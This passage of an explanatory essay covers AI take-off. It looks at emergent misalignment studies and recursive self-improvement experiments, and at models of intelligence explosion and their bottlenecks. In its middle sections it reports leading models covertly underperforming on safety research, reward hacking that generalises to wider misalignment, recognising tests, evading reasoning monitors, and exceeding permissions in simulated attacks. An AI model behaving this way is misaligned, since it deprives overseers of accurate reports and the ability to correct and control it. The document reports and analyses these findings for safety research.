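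To calculate the susceptibility, the researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the network, favouring those that still perform well. They look at changes to one part, such as a single layer, and check whether the changes that make the mouse perform worse overall also make it perform especially badly from the chosen starting position. A susceptibility near zero suggests that the part matters little for that position. A positive value means that making the position more common would increase the part's complexity, and a negative value means it would reduce it.

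In the first stage, the mouse behaved the same way everywhere, but its susceptibilities already differed between positions from which it could reach the cheese by moving up and left and positions from which it couldn't. This difference affected its behaviour only in the second stage, when the layers that process the image also became much more important.

An unusual group of starting positions also stood out in the first stage, with the mouse in the top row or left-hand column and the cheese next to the top-left corner. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, the proportion of runs that reached the third stage fell from 91 to 67 percent. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner left it at 89 percent. The measure had therefore identified starting positions that helped cause a later change in behaviour.

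The network also kept changing after the mouse had learned to find the cheese from everywhere. At the start of the third stage, it seemed to have one way of handling the positions that the corner strategy had already solved and another for the rest. As training continued, the two groups became more alike and the overall size of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

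Another test complicates this account of gradual simplification. The researchers pushed the network's internal activity towards the pattern it would show if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, and measured how hard they had to push before the mouse went the wrong way. Some directions were harder to disrupt than others. This difference persisted to the end of training even as the susceptibilities became more alike, but the researchers don't know why.

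Two agents can therefore make the same moves but differ in how easily they are disrupted. The study didn't test whether such differences predict a future switch in outcome. It also relied on conditions that don't hold for large models, including only 14,520 possible starting states and an exact calculation of the best reward. Researchers have calculated susceptibilities for a language model with more than a billion parameters, but only for text prediction. Measuring them for agents that learn by reinforcement would take far more computation.

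### Sudden misalignment in language models

A language model's behaviour can change broadly after narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reproduced it by training only a very small set of additional weights. They reported that these weights abruptly changed direction at one point during fine-tuning.

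In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this result is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Every few steps, they compared the direction the additional weights had just moved with the direction they moved next. They found a similar turn near step 200 of the first round, but none in the later rounds, even though the model's answers improved abruptly when the sound advice began.

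The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound advice and to resist the next round of risky advice. But the sound answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. Their scoring could also exaggerate jumps, because it counted an answer as misaligned only if another model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so the evidence that the broad change happens is better than the evidence that it happens at a single moment.

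Even without a sharp transition, the change may come late enough in training that developers can avoid it by stopping early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps while they learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had completed 93 percent of their learning on the task before the wider misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. Stopping early works only if developers are testing for the harmful behaviour and want the model to learn the task.

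### Evidence from leading models

Small experiments can show that a switch is possible and help explain how it happens, but they don't show how often to expect one in a leading model. No one told the mouse to find cheese, whereas a large language model trains on many different tasks, often with instructions that state the goal, which should rule out some simple confusions. But it also has many more chances to learn shortcuts that its developers haven't noticed.

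Anthropic found evidence of this in 2025, when models that learned to get rewards on its real coding tasks without doing the intended work also became misaligned in other situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute later reproduced parts of this result. In Anthropic's experiment, safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat-style tests, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

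In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10 percent of the scored items when OpenAI described coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 percent when OpenAI described matching tasks as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier leading model, showed almost no difference between the two.

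IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that the gap grew gradually during Astra's reinforcement learning, from almost nothing to 6 percentage points. A new behaviour can therefore develop gradually during training but seem to appear all at once to someone who compares only the released models.

It is unclear whether Astra developed a tendency to avoid safety research. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt, and some of the tasks involved work such as training other models to evade monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hold back safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it hasn't established the cause.

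Other changes came as models got better at finishing difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to attack software suppliers without authorisation. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less likely to leave work unfinished but more likely to exceed its permissions. These results are consistent with a more persistent system reaching outcomes that its predecessors didn't, but they don't show a sharp threshold. Because training changed between the models, the results also don't show whether the cause was new preferences or greater ability.

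### Would testing give enough warning?

A fast take-off makes any switch in the outcomes an AI pursues more dangerous because developers have less time to notice it, find the cause and retrain the system. Test results also go out of date sooner. Tests of a system that is 97 percent reliable are weak evidence of what it will choose at 98 percent, and a system that learns while it works could make that improvement after testing ends.

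The main reason for optimism is that training is gradual, so developers who test often should see partial switches first. The 100-step example supports this if the system also meets easier opportunities. An outcome worth 10 that takes 50 steps becomes worth trying at about 95.5 percent reliability, well before the system reaches the 97.7 percent needed for the 100-step version. Developers could create such opportunities in a closed test and watch for the first bad choice.

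Testing has already worked in at least one case. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release after internal tests found problems with deception and staying within limits users set.

The length of the warning still depends on take-off speed. Going from 95.5 to 97.7 percent reliability roughly halves the error rate. If that takes six months, a company that tests every month gets about six chances to see the system choose the easier opportunity before it would choose the harder one. If it takes a week, the company may not run any tests in between. Developers could test after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed time, but people would still need time to understand a bad result.

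Frequent tests also help only if the system behaves the same way in them as it would elsewhere. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers an AI that pursues one goal under some conditions and a different one otherwise. If its goal differs only when nobody is testing it, or when it has a resource that no test provides, its developers could see perfect behaviour at every stage of training.

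Leading models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the evaluator Apollo Research considered its results less informative because of this. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next released version showed still more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, though recognition doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere. Developers can compare test results with monitored real work, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but by then the model can already affect the world outside the test.

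## How could AI that does AI research speed up take-off?

The time available for testing depends on how quickly each improved system follows the last. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of developing the next system. In the research feedback loop, AI takes over some or all of that work, so better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI.

Unlike inner adaptation, this loop can work even if the system doing the research doesn't itself improve. The system might write training code, design experiments or prepare data for the next model's outer training. It could retain nothing from one day to the next and still speed up progress, as long as its code and results are saved.

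In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He called the result an intelligence explosion. In 2013, Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue that an explosion could last anywhere from seconds to years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) contrast this with their own evidence from modern machine learning, where researchers can estimate how quickly software improves and how much work that takes.

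### Whether the doublings speed up

"Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and harnesses. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple example to show how software could improve faster and faster on a fixed set of chips.

Suppose a set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that the ideas in two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, but two researchers can write those in a month and a half. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long as the last. All the doublings would then happen within eight months of the start, however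 many there are.

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the researchers have to write 2, then 6, then 18. That takes 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice the effort of the last, because the workforce then grows faster than the effort required.

Returns to research, *r*, expresses this as a single number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort counts all the work so far, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people. If *r* is constant, efficiency *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*, where *E* is cumulative effort. The pace then follows in four steps:

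1. To double *S*, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. If AI does all the research and computing power is fixed, doubling *S* also doubles the amount of research labour.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a month:

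| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, months. Real software can't improve without limit, so *r* has to fall at some point, and the calculation shows only that progress would accelerate until then.

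Progress can be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this to the yearly improvement in leading systems in 2025 from software and hardware combined. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson considered a tenfold speed-up in software progress once AI could do all the research. A year at that pace would be like going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4, but starting from a system that already matched the staff of a leading laboratory. He thought this could happen even if progress later slowed.

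### Estimating *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because the same ratio applies to human researchers. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the median family of computer algorithms has become about 28 percent more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States has grown about 7 percent per year. That suggests an *r* of around 4, though the number of programmers is a very rough measure of research on algorithms.

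Forethought collects estimates for several narrower fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the one for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates measure only efficiency, and software research also makes models more capable, so Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power.

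Davidson and Houlden go through the adjustments one by one, starting from image recognition:

| What they take into account | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Better fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
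| Improvements becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

They use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median is too close to 1 to settle whether progress would accelerate. For instance, their first adjustment doubles the estimate, but small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other adjustments unchanged gives a final estimate of about 1.0.

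### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden used their estimates to simulate what would happen after AI took over all the research at a leading company. They assumed the company could replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would provide 900 times as much research labour, but software progress would speed up by much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and often duplicate each other's work.

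In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI that does AI research initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers estimated the effect of such a system on AI progress as a whole, and their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When they considered sources of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

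Duplicated work and the need for experiments also make the later acceleration gentler than in the table of doublings. In the simulation, each doubling takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before, where *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. The simple derivation assumes *p* = 1, but their median is 0.3. At *r* = 2, each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last, not 0.71. The threshold for acceleration is still *r* = 1.

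The simulation also has a ceiling on software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, when AI first takes over the research, software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. Software and computing power together have recently improved AI training about tenfold each year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. *r* falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling, and on the median figures it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there.

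Estimates of the ceiling are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such system takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible, since people learn from little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects and have brains with physical constraints that computers lack.

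The forecast is in years of overall AI progress at recent rates:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so it would take six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress through software alone. They think that making thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

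The chances of making three or ten years of overall progress in one year depend surprisingly little on whether progress accelerates. If the pace stayed at its initial level all year, three years of progress would require a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years at least 20. Under the distribution Davidson and Houlden use for the speed-up, the chances of reaching those levels are about 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as in the full simulation. Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. At a steady pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months is only 21 percent, about half the chance in the simulation.

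Someone who doubts that *r* is above 1 should therefore still take the one-year forecast seriously, unless they also doubt the initial speed-up. The simulation assumes that nobody slows the work to check for safety or legal problems, but it also holds computing power fixed, which real companies probably wouldn't do. Davidson and Houlden reached the same main conclusion in a version where training runs had to get shorter as progress accelerated, and in another where AI took over the research gradually.

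### How long each round takes

In the row for *r* = 2, the later doublings become absurdly short. If the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about 32 hours and the twentieth about one hour. Ord examined what would have to happen for progress to follow such a curve. He found that the answer depends on what he calls generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop.

AI improves in steps. Researchers might spend months designing and training a new AI system, and it can't contribute to research until it is ready. Most models of the loop instead treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps to produce the next.

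Suppose every generation takes three months. The first new generation is twice as efficient as its predecessor, the second is 4 times as efficient as the first, the third is 16 times as efficient as the second, and the fourth is 256 times as efficient as the third. After a year, the system is about 33,000 times as efficient as at the start, and its average doubling time has fallen from 3 months in the first generation to 1.5, then 0.75, then less than 0.4. Efficiency still never reaches infinity, though a graph of it might look as if it will at a definite date, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

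Ord proves that a truly infinite rise requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A slower decrease, such as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, isn't enough, because that sum grows without limit. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed amount, though the same small gain in each generation would be enough.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. A loop that redesigns a harness can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. His most plausible scenario has four phases:

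- People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially.
- AI does more and more of it, generations get shorter and growth speeds up.
- Generations reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
- AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

Ord's result shows that acceleration could stop well before software reaches a ceiling, because the loop can't get any shorter. It doesn't refute these models, since hardly anyone who uses them expects AI to become infinitely capable. Progress in the third phase could still be extremely fast. If the shortest possible generation were two weeks and each one doubled efficiency, software would become about 67 million times as efficient in a year. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

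Ord's analysis also weakens the case for relying on measurements of *r*. An estimate above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the outcome depends on how returns change later and how far generation time can fall. If AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising in the same way, growth would be faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

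### Efficiency and capability

Ord also notes that many recent models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. They treat an improvement in ability as equivalent to running more copies of the AI. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students could replace one of the world's best AI researchers.

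Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. It defines capability as the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much useful work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. When computing power and the number of human researchers are fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

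If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Let *L* be the amount of human research labour and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can't exceed

*L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With Tadepalli's main value, σ = 0.61, output can rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent of them.

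If only capability improves, AI labour becomes the bottleneck, because AI can do more tasks but the same chips have to cover all of them. If the chips can do as much work as 1,000 researchers and the company employs another 1,000, its output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

The *r* in Forethought's model therefore becomes two numbers, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency gains, which together suggest that AI needs about 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second (0.92/0.86) gives returns to efficiency of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

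Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from how long tasks take people. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software, and estimates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These estimates give returns to capability of 3.45, well above the threshold.

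Both figures are very uncertain:

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Better measurement of how fast efficiency improves would also reduce the uncertainty more than perfect knowledge of everything else combined. One of the four estimates of that rate is about 9 percent a year, and another is more than threefold a year.

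The figure for efficiency may be too low. In Tadepalli's model, doing an automated task better counts as a gain in efficiency, but the data mostly measure the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, so they miss improvements beyond that score. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of *r* for a similar reason. Tadepalli also cites an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

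The model could also make acceleration look too likely because it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be an important bottleneck. It could make acceleration look too unlikely because it treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, although such a system might find approaches that people would never have tried.

Forethought's calculation begins once AI can do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep a share of the tasks, but progress can accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. Progress could therefore start to accelerate before AI can replace every researcher.

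### An agent that improves a research agent

These models estimate the returns to AI research mainly from work done by people. A few experiments have begun to test what happens when AI makes the improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites a research agent's harness without changing the weights of the underlying models.

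AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for machine learning, for difficult scheduling and routing problems, and for running other AI agents. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and proposes a new version. The system gives the new version the same budget for each task and grades its results on data the research agent couldn't see. If the new version gets the highest grade so far, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

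In one eight-day run, AIDE² graded the original agent, attempted 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the longer series of improvements may have involved some luck.

The final agent pursued several approaches to a problem, whereas the original kept refining whichever solution had the highest score. When progress stalled, it could develop its best solution in a different direction. It also summarised its earlier attempts instead of rereading all of them, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. This left more of its fixed budget for further attempts.

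These gains extended to unfamiliar work. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select it, including one on weather forecasting. It was also less likely to exploit a flawed measure of success. When asked to speed up small programs for AI chips, the original agent produced speed-ups that did not carry over to real training in 55 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-built one.

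This is good evidence that AI can improve a research agent without human help. It is weaker evidence that the gains compound, because the improved agents weren't used to make further improvements. Weco's human-built agent wrote every new version over the eight days, and its own ability to edit code stayed the same while the code it was editing improved.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, which asks whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. They took the best agent from the first 50 versions and had it rewrite its own code in three new runs. In three other runs, the human-built agent rewrote the same starting code. Each run had 50 steps:

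| Agent doing the rewriting | Average final grade | Steps to get near the final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Improved agent | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The improved agent may have been faster, but the results varied too much to tell from three runs of each agent. The researchers consider the test inconclusive and say a decisive one would be prohibitively expensive.

The original eight-day run and both sets of new runs all ended with grades of about 0.78, so there may be little left to gain from a better harness around this particular model. That would fit Ord's expectation that fast loops soon run out of improvements. AIDE²'s loop was fast, averaging about two hours per version, far less than it takes to train a new model. The experiment didn't test whether a stronger model would have raised the limit.

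### An agent that improves training

An agent could contribute more directly to outer training by improving the optimizer, the program that decides how to adjust a network's weights at each step. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, October 2026) tested this on small networks. During a training run, an AI agent read reports on how the network was learning and could rewrite the optimizer up to 20 times.

An agent with only a fixed prompt starts from scratch on every run. RSI-Opt adds a second agent, which studies past runs and edits a playbook of advice and a library of tested code for the first agent to use. It produced five generations of four new versions each. In one case, it tried a different way of updating weights on a small test network, noted that the method might also work on the real task, and added it to the playbook. The score on that task later rose from about 9 to 19.

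Lu and colleagues measured how far each result exceeded that of an ordinary, fixed optimizer, in units of the normal variation between training runs. The averages for agents using Claude Opus 5.5 were:

| Version | Three tasks used to develop the playbook | Three unfamiliar machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| After generation 1 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| After generation 3 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
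| Final version | 14.3 | 8.2 |

Performance kept improving on the familiar tasks, but on the unfamiliar ones it peaked after one generation and then fell below the level the agent reached without any playbook. Early versions of the playbook contained general advice, such as making one careful change near the start and smaller adjustments towards the end. Later versions increasingly recorded what had worked on the three familiar tasks.

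A developer who looked only at the familiar tasks would therefore have seen steady self-improvement, although most of the later gains were specialised. In a research feedback loop, this could make progress look faster than it was. More varied tasks might prevent this, but testing each generation would then take longer and cost more.

The playbook did help other models. On six unfamiliar tasks, including three that involved solving equations from physics, it raised GPT-6.1's average from 0.8 to 4.3 and GPT-5.5's from −0.4 to 3.1. Opus 5.5, which had written the playbook, saw its average fall from 5.2 to 4.9. Lessons in text and code can pass from one model to another, but they seem to help most when the model receiving them would otherwise have made worse choices.

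As in the main AIDE² run, the agent that made the improvements did not itself improve. Its instructions and model stayed the same, and the networks it helped train were far too small to replace it. Lu and colleagues also didn't compare their results with 20 independent attempts on the same budget, so they can't say how much each generation gained from building on the last.

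## What could keep take-off slow?

AI could do most AI research and still improve itself slowly if something else held the research back. It might lack computing power for experiments, use up the easy improvements, or run short of data and feedback outside mathematics and code. Some work depends on physical tests that nobody can speed up. Several of these limits would slow AI research itself, while others would mostly delay its effects on the rest of the economy.

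### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs labour and chips. A researcher thinks of a better training method, writes the code, and trains a network to see whether the method works. AI can take over the thinking and programming, but testing the method still requires chips.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting on training runs. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes five. When half of the research time can't be sped up, total speed at most doubles. More generally, if a share *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

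1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times as fast:

| Share of time that can't be sped up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The usual reply is that a company wouldn't keep running the same experiments. Once AI thinking is plentiful and chips are scarce, it makes sense to think harder before each run. AI researchers could check the code for bugs first, try the idea on a small network, and stop runs that are clearly failing. If this made half of the runs in the example unnecessary, the project could take as little as two and a half weeks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes the same point about models of economic growth. These models can be built on the assumption that new ideas help equally with every task, but companies would have a strong incentive to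 look for ideas that help with the bottleneck.

Better software also lets the same chips do more. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* collects estimates that the computing power needed to pretrain a model to a given level falls severalfold each year, though it describes the exact figures as doubtful. After a year, the same chips could run several times as many experiments at that level.

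Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, labour and chips are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher the elasticity, the more extra thinking can make up for missing chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gave a company 900 times as much research labour. In a standard economic formula that gives labour and chips equal weight, that much labour with no extra chips would raise research output as follows:

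| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

A fairly small disagreement about the elasticity therefore leads to very different forecasts. Past data can't easily settle it, because AI companies have added staff and chips at the same time. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to support the possibility that computing power for experiments is a strong complement to labour, which would put the elasticity near the top of the table. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether this would stop the loop. A company could learn more by giving similar teams of AI agents different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

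Thinking harder before each run has limits too. Some training methods help large models but not small ones, so a company that tested everything on small models would miss them. A company would also need some large experiments to find out which results from small models carry over to large ones.

The extra labour may be worth less than its quantity suggests, because it would consist of many copies of the same model. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he collects, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and his charts extend the curves to a billion agents. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people attribute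 to a large swarm of agents, suggests that swarms can sometimes do very hard work, but it doesn't show how much a swarm a tenth of the size would have achieved.

### Improvements that get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each can bring a large gain, but only once. The same seems to happen across the economy. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

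In September 2026, Naam estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate depends on current data. He expects diminishing returns to continue even when AI does all the research, and he thinks runaway improvement would probably require a major conceptual breakthrough.

Suppose we measure a loop's strength by the size of the further improvement each improvement leads to, relative to the first, so that a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak then has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A 10 percent gain in AI would lead to another 1 to 2 percent, followed by ever smaller gains, for a total of 11.1 to 12.5 percent. AI would be helping, but the pace would still depend mostly on how many people and chips companies added.

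A gap of this size may be easier to close than it sounds. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represents AI progress as a network of feedback loops, where a loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths. Suppose a loop has three links, each with a strength of 0.6. The loop's strength is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. It would have to be more than four times as strong to sustain an acceleration, but each link would need to be only two thirds stronger. Like Naam, Wu finds in a rough calculation that the loops aren't yet strong enough, but the calculation also suggests that they are getting stronger.

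Wu distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI might improve quickly at narrow capabilities without improving much at broad ones, as happened on a small scale with RSI-Opt's playbook.

### What Naam's evidence shows now

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed 80 percent of the time on three-hour programming tasks. Naam concludes that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks are different.

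An AI researcher with an 86 percent chance of succeeding at each task would finish only about 5 percent of 20-task projects if it worked alone and every task had to succeed the first time, though in practice it could often retry. Naam also cites a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but completes none of them on its own. AI could speed up research a great deal under those conditions, so its lack of independence is better evidence against a fully automated loop than against faster progress.

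Some of this evidence is out of date. OpenAI's figures end in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, according to Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This contradicts Naam's claim about the pace of progress, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because good tools could double the pace once without making each later improvement come faster than the last.

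### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion, they find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. They accept that progress has accelerated, so METR's finding doesn't undermine their argument. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

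Rising costs rule out acceleration only if they rise faster than AI adds research labour. Spending is an imperfect guide to whether this will happen because it includes both salaries and chips, and AI may make research labour much cheaper but not chips.

If most of the extra money goes on chips, Garicano and Imas's finding mainly supports the argument about computing power. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions that some sceptics of METR's report take this view, objecting that spending on computing power seems to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

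AI progress could also bring in the money to cover the rising cost of further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper, describes an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research, and a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth can become explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The economic loop is likely to be slow, however, because even a company that raises money in weeks needs much longer to build data centres and their power supply.

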